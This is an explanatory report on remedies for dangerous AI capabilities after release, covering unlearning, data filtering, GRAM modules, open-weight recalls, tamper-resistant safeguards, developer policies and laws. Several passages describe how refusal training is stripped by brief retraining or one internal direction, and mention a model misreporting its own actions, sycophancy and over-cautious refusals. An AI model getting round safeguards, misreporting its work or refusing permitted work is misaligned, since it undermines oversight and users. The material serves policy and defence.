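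They then trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by 5% to 6%. Restoring the knowledge of biology took 350 training steps, the same as for a model trained on strictly filtered data, but only 50 for a model treated with RMU.

#### One model with several switches

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects and larger models. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for each sensitive subject. The four subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. The developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run yields a model with 16 settings. For example, the developer could switch virology on for a hospital laboratory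 and off for the public.

Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM worked nearly as well as filtering at every size, and the gap between models with and without the sensitive knowledge grew with size. Producing five versions took five training runs with filtering and one with GRAM. When they labelled half the data, GRAM removed much more of the knowledge than filtering did.

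Neither method removed all ability to predict the sensitive texts, though. In the half-labelled test, the GRAM model with a module switched off still predicted them as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training, and the model trained on filtered data did as well as one that had completed 85%. Much of this remaining ability is probably general skill with language, which matters less in larger models. But Roland and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text, so they did not show that someone using the models would fail at a dangerous task. They also retrained the models on only about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien, Casper and colleagues used.

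A simpler method did nearly as well. The developer trains a model without the sensitive texts, freezes it, and then teaches each sensitive subject to a small add-on called an adapter. Deleting an adapter leaves a model that was never trained on that subject's labelled texts. This fits Deeb and Roger's finding that knowledge learned late in training is easier to remove. Adapters worked less well than GRAM when several were active at once or when many labels were missing. But they require fewer changes to pretraining, so a developer with good labels might prefer them.

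Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, has not used it in any production model and is not sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues don't know whether later stages of training, such as refusal training, would strengthen the separation or weaken it. They also expect that putting the method into production would take significant effort. Every extra switch also adds more versions of the model to test.

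If it works in large models, it could make fixes considerably faster. The developer could build and test each setting before release, so during an incident it would only have to detect the problem, decide how to respond and roll out the change.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Largest model tested | Extra training cost | Loss of useful ability | Resistance to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
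| Unlearning (Deeb and Roger) | 8 billion weights | None before release, a short round afterwards | Up to 5% of accuracy on other subjects | Weak: at least 88% of accuracy returned |
| Document filtering (*Deep Ignorance*) | 6.9 billion | Less than 1% | None found in unrelated subjects | More than ten times that of earlier methods |
| Token filtering (Rathi and Radford) | 1.8 billion | A small fraction | Slight, in biology | 13 times that of RMU |
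| Reserved weights (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million | 5% to 6% | Slight | 7 times that of RMU |
| GRAM modules (Roland and colleagues) | 5 billion | No extra computing in the main test, but a somewhat larger model | Slight | Close to filtering, against a small attack |

Unlearning is the only method in the table that a developer can choose after discovering the danger. All the others require the developer to name the dangerous subject before training starts. Because of absorption, the developer doesn't have to find every dangerous text, but it still has to build a module for that subject if it wants to be able to switch one off later.

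Developers can most easily name the subject they want to remove when it is a body of knowledge such as virology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems to work better on broad subjects than on narrow behaviours. Neither filtering nor routing is an obvious fix for a fault like GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to misreport its own actions, because the model did not learn to do that from a distinct body of writing.

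Hacking falls somewhere in between. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists it among the abilities that filtering may be unable to separate from useful ones. The same ability to find flaws can be used to repair them or to exploit them. GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from research papers on the subject, so removing it might do little to a model that had become good at finding flaws by practising on ordinary code.

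A rough calculation with invented figures shows when a compartment is worth its cost. Suppose that training a model costs $500 million and takes 90 days, and that a dangerous ability does $2 million of harm a day until the developer removes it. Removing it by retraining would cost $680 million, including $180 million of harm in the meantime. A compartment that adds 5% to the cost of training costs $25 million, or about 3.7% of $680 million, so it is worth building if the developer thinks the chance of having to remove that subject is higher than 3.7%. The threshold would be higher if a classifier could contain most of the harm during retraining or if the compartment might fail.

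Filtering is the better choice for a subject that hardly any customer needs, since it costs less than 1% and leaves nothing for a thief to switch back on. Someone who steals a GRAM model with all its modules also gets the dangerous knowledge, though a developer could lower this risk by storing the sensitive modules separately and running them only for vetted customers.

### When only retraining will do

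If a model learned something dangerous during ordinary pretraining and the developer built no compartment for it, the only dependable way to remove it is to train a new model without the relevant data. Developers can avoid retraining many hosted models by blocking requests or limiting who uses them. Retraining becomes necessary when those controls aren't enough, or when the developer wants to give the weights to somebody it can't supervise.

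An earlier saved copy of the model is unlikely to help. If the dangerous texts were mixed in throughout training, every useful copy will already have been trained on some of them. A developer could keep the most sensitive material for the end of training and save a copy just before it, much as Roland and colleagues did with adapters. This takes little extra computation, but somebody has to sort the data first.

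Retraining is too slow to be an emergency fix. Even one of the 6.9-billion-weight research models in *Deep Ignorance* would take a week or more to train on 80 Nvidia H100 chips at typical speeds, and filtering its data took another day and a half. A leading commercial model needs thousands of times as much computing, and its pretraining alone often takes months. The developer must then repeat the later stages of training and all the safety tests. The developer therefore needs another way to contain the harm until the new model is ready.

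A developer may be able to take a shortcut by making a model unlearn something and then training a new one from scratch to imitate it. Rathi and Radford describe experiments in which Lee and colleagues tried this on models with at most 500 million weights. The new model copies only what the old one displays, so it doesn't pick up most of the knowledge still hidden in it. It resisted retraining about as well as a model trained only on harmless data. A developer would still have to pay for another large training run.

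A model trained without the dangerous texts might still work out their contents from other things it has learned. *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises this doubt about models that keep learning after release. General biology contains much of what someone would need to reason towards a weapon, and a filter broad enough to remove all of it would leave a model of little use to biologists. As models get better at reasoning, developers can rely less on gaps in the training data and will have to test more often whether those gaps still prevent the dangerous capability.

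## What can be prepared when the weights are public

Supporters and opponents of open release agree that a developer can't force a fix onto copies of a model that people have already downloaded. OpenAI rolled back its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, but it could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, people were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month.

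### A recall that came hours too late

Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a further-trained version of the open model Mixtral-8x22B, on 15 April 2024. They deleted it within hours. The next day the team apologised and said it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a required step before release, as Android Authority reported.

By then several people had re-uploaded the model to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. The hosting company OctoAI had also put it online. OctoAI kept offering the model under another name and ran its own toxicity tests, according to its *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. On 26 April, a GitHub user published a list of surviving copies, *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models* (ethanc8, 2024), and invited others to add to it.

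The list came with a warning that nobody had checked whether the copies matched the originals. So the recall left the model in circulation and removed the one source users could trust. The damage may have been small, since Microsoft withdrew the model because Microsoft had skipped a test, not because the model had failed one. A release checklist would have prevented this at almost no cost.

### Whose copies get the fix

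A correction to an open model can still do some good if the people who run the model want it. The earlier formula needs one more factor for this:

n × h × (T0 − T1) × p × a > C

Here a is the share of the harm that comes from copies whose owners install the fix. In the invented example, preparation avoided $50.4 million of harm a year and cost $30 million. With an open model, preparation breaks even only if a reaches about 60%.

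For accidents, a could be that high. A company whose help desk runs on a faulty model usually welcomes a better one. But if the company has trained the model further on its own documents, it has to repeat that work on the corrected version. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that such training can weaken a model's safeguards even when the documents are harmless, so it may undo the fix. When many products are built on a few open models, one uncorrected flaw can cause failures in many of them at once.

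For deliberate misuse, a is close to zero, and the dispute over open weights is mostly about this kind of harm.

### The case for holding weights back

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in 2023 that some future models might be too risky to open-source, at least at first, and looked for other ways to get the benefits of openness. Their reasoning resembles Arrow and Fisher's argument for waiting to develop a valley, because a developer can publish weights later but can't take them back.

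Tse and colleagues accept much of this, even though some of them work at Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its GLM models. The others work at Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise. Their framework lists what a developer loses by releasing the weights. The developer can't see how people use the model, so it may never hear about misuse. Anyone can delete the filters around the model. A small number of harmful examples can undo the model's refusal training, and an attacker doesn't have to collect them because the model can write them.

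Most people lack the skill or hardware to remove a large model's safeguards, but they don't need either if one capable team does it and uploads the result. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, and testing what a well-equipped attacker could turn it into rather than how it behaves at release.

### The case for publishing them

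Supporters of openness reply that a release should be judged by how much it adds to what people can already do. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues made this argument about marginal risk in 2024. If an open model only repeats what other tools already offer cheaply, withholding it protects hardly anyone. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, recommended monitoring open models for risks and did not call for restricting them.

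*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the American company Thinking Machines, applies the test to Inkling, a model whose weights the company published in 2026. The company ran its own evaluations, had four outside organisations test the model, and retrained it to comply with harmful requests. The results were similar to those of existing open models, so it concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

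This reasoning is sound for a single release, but it can go wrong over a series because each new model raises the standard of comparison for the next. If each of ten releases is 5% more dangerous than the last, the tenth is 63% more dangerous than the model before the first, even though no single increase looked alarming. Tse and colleagues therefore ask developers to review the cumulative increase. It also matters whether the comparison is with open or hosted models. A developer can still patch or withdraw a hosted model, so releasing an open model of equal ability makes a removable risk permanent.

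The second argument for openness is that many people can look for faults. Working on open weights helped outside researchers discover how shallow refusal training is. They found, for example, that changing a single direction in a model's internal signals can remove its refusals. Thinking Machines gives this as a reason to let safety researchers study a model's weights. But finding a fault in a public model doesn't repair the copies people already have, so the discovery may help the next model more than the current one. Tse and colleagues add that outsiders need the skills and coordination to act on what they find.

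Customers also gain protection from sudden withdrawal. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, calls open models a dependable base that providers cannot change or discontinue. Fable 5's users had no such base in June 2026. Open models can also help when other models' safeguards are over-cautious. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models, leading American models refused to help, so it used Z.ai's open GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The protection from withdrawal unavoidably applies to justified withdrawals as well as mistaken ones.

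### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The clearest harm so far comes from modified open-weight image generators, which *Open Technical Problems* reports have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. People have also retrained thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards, so the practice is now routine. That number alone is weak evidence of harm, because some users just want fewer needless refusals.

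The best evidence on hacking is about what models are able to do. In July 2026, AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Safeguards hardly hindered AISI's testing. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but it complied after AISI repeated the request a few times.

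British and American government testers then tried Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models on offensive tasks, and its safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits. A few weeks later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. It scored 84.5 on a test of finding software flaws, slightly ahead of Fable 5 at 83.8, according to Z.ai's own figures, collected in Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The model was still worse than the best closed models at turning flaws into working attacks.

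OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open models this good at hacking would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that the alarm might be exaggerated, citing tests of Kimi K3. Brockman is not a neutral judge, because his company sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. But the Kimi K3 tests offer little reassurance either, because GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score on one test of exploiting flaws.

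A developer that withholds its weights can't stop a rival from publishing similar ones, so its caution has limited effect. Many of the best open models come from China, so much depends on that country's policy on releasing them. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that President Xi Jinping called in a July speech for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance the two.

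Meanwhile, the two camps have come closer, and people now argue less about whether openness is good and more about which models to open, when, and to whom. Seger and Rishi Bommasani, who worked with Kapoor on the 2024 paper, both contributed to *Open Technical Problems*. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several tiers of access instead of a choice between open and closed. CFG's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* would set stricter conditions for more capable models and suggests that some weights might in future go only to verified users.

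### California's "full shutdown" clause

In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Before training began, developers had to build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". An early version of the bill defined this as ending the operation of a model, including "all copies and derivative models", on all computers in the possession of "a person", without specifying which person.

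Read literally, the clause could cover every laptop with a copy of the model. Tech Policy Press' *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* objected that no developer could take back files from so many owners, since people had downloaded Meta's open model Llama 3 more than eight million times in a month. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Fei-Fei Li, co-director of an AI institute at Stanford University, feared that other companies would not build on a model that might stop working.

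These objections make different assumptions about whether a developer can switch off downloaded copies. If it can't, the companies that build on those copies have nothing to fear from the switch, but no developer could have met the requirement and published its weights. The clause would in effect have banned open release of the largest models. If a developer did find a way to build such a switch, Li's worry would apply.

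Amendments narrowed the definition to computers held by the original developer or by the operator of a computing cluster, a large group of linked machines. They also exempted models a developer licenses to anyone without negotiation. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) believed the bill was never intended to make developers responsible for other people's copies. Later wording limited the duty to models "controlled by the developer". A California Assembly committee assured open-source users that the models they downloaded would not contain an "immutable kill switch".

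Even after this change, Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* argued that the bill's liability rules made open models difficult, if not impossible, at the frontier. Another change exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on further training an existing model from the bill's obligations, according to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

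Developers could obey the amended clause, but it no longer covered the copies that are hardest to stop. A developer could have escaped the shutdown duty for a copy by giving it away. For a later AI bill, a California Assembly committee asked only that developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, without requiring them to be able to do so.

### Five ways to prepare

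No law or technique can recall public weights, so a developer has to do most of its work before publishing them. The table shows what five kinds of preparation achieve before release and after someone finds a fault.

| Preparation | Before the weights are public | After someone finds a fault in public copies |
|---|---|---|
| Staged access | Reveals faults while the developer can still withdraw the model | Nothing, unless the developer has kept part of the model |
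| Worst-case testing | Shows what a copy without safeguards can do | Helps to judge how serious the fault is |
| Safeguards against retraining | Make removal more expensive | Little, because the developer can't update them |
| A channel to hosts | Gives the developer a list of whom to warn | Can stop or correct copies on cooperative platforms |
| Time for outside defences | Lets defenders repair their own systems | Works against every copy, but only for harms that defenders expected |

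#### Staged access

In a staged release, a developer widens access in steps and publishes the weights last, if at all. Thinking Machines describes a sequence that can start with a limited group using the hosted model and continue with monitored public access. Before the last step, users can train the model on their own data while the company keeps the weights. Vetted defenders and researchers get special access during these stages. Until the developer publishes the weights, it can use every remedy that a hosted model allows.

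Z.ai did a short version of this in August 2026. It wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected". It announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights until 28 August and let vetted security partners test the model first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly delayed weights for safety reasons.

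If a typical serious fault takes an average of 60 days of use to come to light, and is equally likely to do so on any day it has not yet appeared, a two-week stage would catch only 21% of such faults, while a 90-day stage would catch 78%. A small group of testers might need even longer. Some misuse may not show up however long the stage lasts, because an attacker who expects the weights soon has good reason to hold off until then.

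A developer could also permanently keep some of the model's layers on its own server, while the rest run on the user's machine. Switching off the server would then disable every copy, which would be a true recall. But *Open Technical Problems* explains that the two parts of such a split deployment have to exchange data constantly, which makes the model slow. In small models, attackers can easily reconstruct the missing layers, and nobody knows how much harder this is in large ones.

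Encryption could let people hold a model that runs only on inputs the developer has processed, but current systems are practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, a tiny fraction of the number in a leading model. Tying a model to approved hardware requires special equipment that smaller organisations may be unable to afford. All three methods also take away the independence that many users want from an open model.

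#### Testing a deliberately worsened model

Someone will probably try to adapt a powerful open model for harmful use, so its developer can do this first, in private, and measure the result. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues there trained versions of it for biological and cyber misuse and compared them with other open and closed models. *Open Technical Problems* identified no other leading open model whose developer had reported such a test before release, though Thinking Machines has since run one on Inkling.

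Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested its practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed model from OpenAI, and other open models did about as well. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

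By the added-risk test, gpt-oss changed little, because people could already download models that were about as good. The same figures also support concern about total risk, because several models near expert level could no longer be recalled. OpenAI's test could measure the model's ability, but it can't determine whether a release should be judged by added or total risk.

Most such tests retrain the model, but an attacker can also merge it with another model, delete some of its weights or compress it. A developer that keeps its test set-up can repeat the measurement as attack methods improve, since the published weights do not change.

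These results shorten the deciding stage after someone reports a fault. The developer already has an estimate of the worst that a copy can do, so it can warn the right people without starting a new investigation. It still cannot fix the copies that people are misusing.

#### Safeguards that try to survive retraining

Because refusal training is so easy to undo, researchers have tried to build safeguards that last. In one approach, they repeat three steps:

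1. They copy the model and attack the copy by briefly training it on harmful material.
2. They measure how harmful the copy has become.
3. They adjust the original so that the same attack would work less well, while trying to preserve its other abilities.

In simplified form, the aim is to find weights θ that minimise

average harm of A(θ) over the attacks A + λ × loss of ordinary ability in θ

where A(θ) is the model after an attack and λ sets how much the developer cares about usefulness.

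The approach has a built-in weakness because developers train the model against only the attacks they thought of. Defenders often report that their models withstand thousands of harmful examples or more. *Open Technical Problems* reports that when other researchers attack the same kinds of defences, the best last only several hundred training steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Filtering the training data has given longer-lasting protection than these methods.

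Even a much better safeguard might not deter attackers for long, because only one of them has to break it. If removing it costs $10,000 and 10,000 people then download the altered model, the cost is a dollar per person. A lasting safeguard therefore has to make removal too expensive for the most capable group that would share the result. If the safeguard has a flaw, the developer can't fix it in existing copies.

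Publishing a separate filter alongside the weights, as some developers already do, is simpler and may do more good for honest users. Anyone can switch the filter off, but Tse and colleagues think it still prevents accidental misuse and deters unskilled attackers. Companies can replace a filter without retraining the model, so the developer can send them a correction that is easy to install.

#### A channel to the people who host copies

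Many people use open models through a hosting company instead of downloading them, and others get them from a platform such as Hugging Face, GitHub or the Chinese site ModelScope. Hosted use is more likely for the largest models, because few people own machines that can run them. Cornelißen puts the minimum for GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes and calls the hardware hurdle brutal. A developer that can reach the main hosts quickly may therefore affect a large share of ordinary use.

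Such a channel could have helped with WizardLM-2. OctoAI learned that a test was missing and ran its own, but individuals had posted the copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Microsoft might not have known how to contact them. With little more than staff time, a developer could collect an emergency contact at each host before release and agree on what a warning should contain, such as the affected versions, the severity and whether to pause the model or replace it.

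Developers also need a way to receive reports. Thinking Machines' *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains how outside researchers can report a security flaw to the company and commits the company to working with them on a fix. A developer that can no longer see how people use its model depends heavily on such reports.

Hosts do not always act consistently. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that Hugging Face removed several models that imitated Xi Jinping singing but left up similar ones of Joe Biden. Hosts also have to recognise altered copies under new names. A developer can help by hiding a watermark in the weights before release, and researchers have built tools that identify which model another was derived from. Determined people can defeat both, and no platform can remove a copy from a private machine.

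So this preparation works best against accidents and casual misuse. In the formula, it raises *a* from the few users who read the developer's announcement to everyone on a cooperative platform. That could pass the 60% needed in the invented example if ordinary customers cause the harm, but not if criminals with their own computers do.

#### Time for others to prepare

The remaining option is to make the harm itself harder to do, whichever model someone uses. A company that makes DNA to order can screen every order for dangerous sequences, which works even if nobody knows which model designed them. Similarly, once a software maker has fixed a flaw and its customers have installed the patch, no model can exploit that flaw on their systems.

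AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for this work. Defenders can use the best closed models to find weaknesses before attackers have open models of similar ability. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to its closed model Claude Mythos Preview for this purpose. If open models stayed four to seven months behind, the defenders would have had until between August and November. However, AISI cautioned that its past measurements do not predict how soon open models will match that jump in ability.

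An open-weight developer can give defenders more time to fix flaws by delaying the release of its weights. When it announced GLM-5.3, Z.ai published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities across 269 open-source projects and offered to scan other projects for bugs. But it released the weights just two weeks later. Open-source projects can take more than a month to fix a flaw even after it becomes public, and users then have to install the patch, so many of those projects probably needed more than two weeks.

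A longer delay also makes defenders without access to closed models wait, and Thinking Machines argues that stages must move quickly enough for what defenders learn to stay relevant. A developer could reduce these problems by giving defenders access immediately and basing the timing of the weights' release on how many of the serious flaws have a patch in wide use. The developer would lose some months of attention from open-source users, but defenders would repair weaknesses that other companies' open models may soon be able to find as well.

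## Whether developers will pay without being made to

The developer of a hosted model could buy most of the preparations described so far, but it has too little reason to if it bears only part of the harm. In the earlier hypothetical example, preparation cost $30 million a year and saved the developer about $15 million. The company would pay willingly only if preparation also brought it other benefits worth about $15 million a year.

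### What a developer stands to gain and lose

Much of the harm from misuse falls on people who aren't customers. Someone who loses his savings to a scam written with a chatbot may have no subscription to cancel, so the developer's sales are the same whether it stops the scammer today or next month.

Responding can also cost the developer more than doing nothing. Suppose a model earns $10 million a day and its developer takes it offline for one day. The developer loses $10 million in sales, and if 1% of customers move to a rival that day and stay for a year, it loses another $36.5 million. These figures are invented, but losses of this kind could lead a company with close rivals to leave a doubtful model running while it investigates.

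Anthropic gave a similar reason for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It argued that if one company paused for safety while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic meant pauses in training and release, but a company that withdraws a model for a week has the same problem on a smaller scale.

Competition also gives developers a reason to prepare, though, because a developer that can respond to a fault with something milder than a shutdown will lose fewer customers. Large customers may choose a supplier partly for this reason. A bank comparing two similar models has good reason to prefer the one whose developer promises advance notice and a working substitute. But the bank is paying to keep its own services running, so it won't necessarily pay for faster fixes to faults that hurt only other people.

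Reputation gives developers the most reason to fix faults that the public can see. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI cited its rollback of the sycophantic GPT-4o as proof that it can respond quickly. A developer gets little credit for quietly fixing a jailbreak, and if it quietly leaves the jailbreak open, it loses nothing until somebody uses it.

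Developers also have to fear a blunt government order like the one that led Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline for more than 18 days in June 2026. For the model that earns $10 million a day, an 18-day outage would cost $180 million. Preparation would be worth the missing $15 million if it lowered the yearly chance of such an order by about eight percentage points. That is doubtful, since Anthropic had put a lot of staff on its safeguards before the launch and got the order anyway. Preparation probably lowers the chance only if officials know about it beforehand and trust it.

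Companies have nevertheless paid for some readiness voluntarily. Anthropic (2026) says its own policy pushed it to develop better classifiers by making safeguards a requirement for launching a model, and that the cost to the company was reasonable. It also says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. It is less confident about the future because it thinks a single company may be unable to provide the safeguards that much more capable models need.

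### What companies have promised

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy came close to a firm promise of quick repair. Its "rapid remediation" criterion applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. Before releasing one, Anthropic had to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks "promptly enough" to keep the model from meaningfully increasing an attacker's ability to cause a catastrophe.

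The criterion didn't specify how many hours or days a fix could take. That is defensible, since a one-week fix may be fast enough against an attacker who needs months of help, while a one-hour fix may be too slow against one who needs only a single answer. But an outsider can't check such a promise without knowing both how long fixes take and how much help an attacker needs.

The 2025 policy was more specific about who would act. If a model turned out to need stronger safeguards than it had, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures, such as blocking some answers or using a weaker model for one subject. They would choose the measure that disrupted customers least among those that were safe enough. If none was, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one. Anthropic also promised to run exercises for incidents such as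 severe jailbreaks.

The July 2026 version drops the rapid-remediation criterion, the promise of exercises, and the commitment to withdraw a model that Anthropic can't make safe enough. The company now says it would "strongly consider" pausing development or deployment to make its models safer. It still promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against biological and chemical misuse, including classifiers and bug bounties. It also keeps the officer and a roughly yearly outside review, which checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures but not whether they worked.

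Anthropic's new risk reports, published every three to six months, partly make up for these losses. If the company departs from the safeguards described in a report, it has to track and report noteworthy changes. A developer that published its usual patching time in such a report would have to explain a serious slowdown.

Anthropic now covers its response to safety incidents in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, written for California's AI law. Similarly, OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework as the basis of its safety work and says a second document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties, including incident response.

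That second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Staff judge how severe an incident is, notify the right teams, contain the harm and look for the root cause. Afterwards they may hold a review "if needed". The description doesn't set a deadline for a fix, identify who has to make decisions, or mention rehearsals. OpenAI has targets in minutes for halting its own research systems, so it evidently considers such targets workable.

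Z.ai has made the most specific claims. In the same survey, the Chinese company said it could roll back a model worldwide within 12 hours and had tested this in the past year. It also reported a full emergency drill, a designated incident commander, staff on duty around the clock and contacts at government agencies. It had given the same answers in 2025, yet it has published no safety framework. Because Z.ai releases its models' weights, it can roll back only the copies it hosts itself.

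Google DeepMind and Meta have no published answer to this survey question. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, sets out danger thresholds and the safeguards for each. If a model passes a threshold and poses a serious, unmitigated risk to the public, the company aims to share information with governments but commits to no deadline. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section on governance thin and says the framework relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. In its own framework, also updated in April, Meta promises a report with each major release and protections for employees who raise concerns.

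| Company and source | Time limit for a fix | Decision-maker | Rehearsal | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy of May 2025 | "Promptly enough" | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Exercises promised | Yearly review of procedures |
| Anthropic, policy of July 2026 | None | The same two, for decisions about release | None promised | The same, plus outside review of some risk reports |
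| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | None | Unnamed response teams | None mentioned | Experts, if OpenAI chooses to consult them |
| Z.ai, survey answers | 12 hours for a rollback | An incident commander | At least one drill a year | None mentioned |

Responding to problems found after release has never been central to developers' safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 companies and finds nine common elements, such as danger thresholds, protection of the weights and conditions for halting a release. Repairing a model already in use is not one of the nine, though some companies mention it under safeguards.

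A company can also change a voluntary promise whenever it likes. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development at specified danger levels. Companies sometimes have good reasons for changing their promises. A policy history from Anthropic (2026) records that in 2024 the company finished a round of safety tests three days after its three-month limit. It then extended the limit to six months, partly because short deadlines led to rushed work. The extension may have improved the tests, but nobody outside the company could have enforced the old limit.

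### What the law requires

Several laws now cover what happens after release, and more take effect within weeks. Most of their deadlines are for reporting problems to the authorities, not for fixing them.

| Rule | In force | What it requires after release | Deadline for a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Reporting duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Reports of serious incidents; withdrawal or recall if the Commission requests it | None fixed |
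| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | A published plan; incident reports within 15 days | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | A more detailed plan; incident reports within 72 hours | None |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since September 2026, the rest from December 2027 | Reports of exploited flaws, starting within 24 hours; free security updates | "Without delay" |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Products sold after 9 December 2026 | Compensation for injured people | None, but a missing safety update can create liability |
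| US accord of September 2026 | Auditors by 31 December 2026, control standards by 31 January 2027 | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | None |

The EU has the strongest direct power. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks, like those behind chatbots). The Commission can first hold talks with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers binding. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk systems, but not this power.

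The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more, for breaking the rules on general-purpose models or ignoring such a request. For a developer with $10 billion in sales, 3% is $300 million, so a 5% yearly risk of that fine has an expected cost of $15 million, which equals the missing amount in the earlier example. But a slow repair doesn't necessarily break a rule, so the threat of a fine gives a developer a good reason to be able to withdraw a model on request and a weaker reason to patch it quickly.

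If a model's weights are public, the Commission could order the developer to stop distributing them and perhaps get large European hosts to remove their copies, but it could not retrieve the rest.

Most large developers can show that they comply with the Act by following its Code of Practice, and those that don't must show it some other way, according to METR. The Code gives a developer two to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The developer must then send an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem. The reports must include the timeline, the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective action. Regulators will therefore collect much of the evidence on repair times that is missing today, though the Code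 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

California's law requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish and follow a safety framework, which must cover how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The term covers only deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A jailbreak that nobody has used to hurt anyone usually doesn't count, so the law's 15-day reporting period often starts only after the harm has happened. If people are in imminent danger, the developer has 24 hours to warn the authorities. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far less than the $30 million that preparation costs in the example.

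New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and lawmakers have since amended it. METR describes it as quite similar to California's law, except that it requires faster reporting and more detailed frameworks.

The Cyber Resilience Act is the only one of these laws that directly requires companies to repair flaws without delay. It covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, and in most cases manufacturers must provide security updates for at least five years. The Act was not written with chatbots in mind, and it probably does not cover a model that a company offers only through a website, though it may cover an app and the remote service the app needs. It is also unclear whether a jailbreak is a security flaw under the Act if it produces a dangerous answer but gives no one access to a computer or its data.

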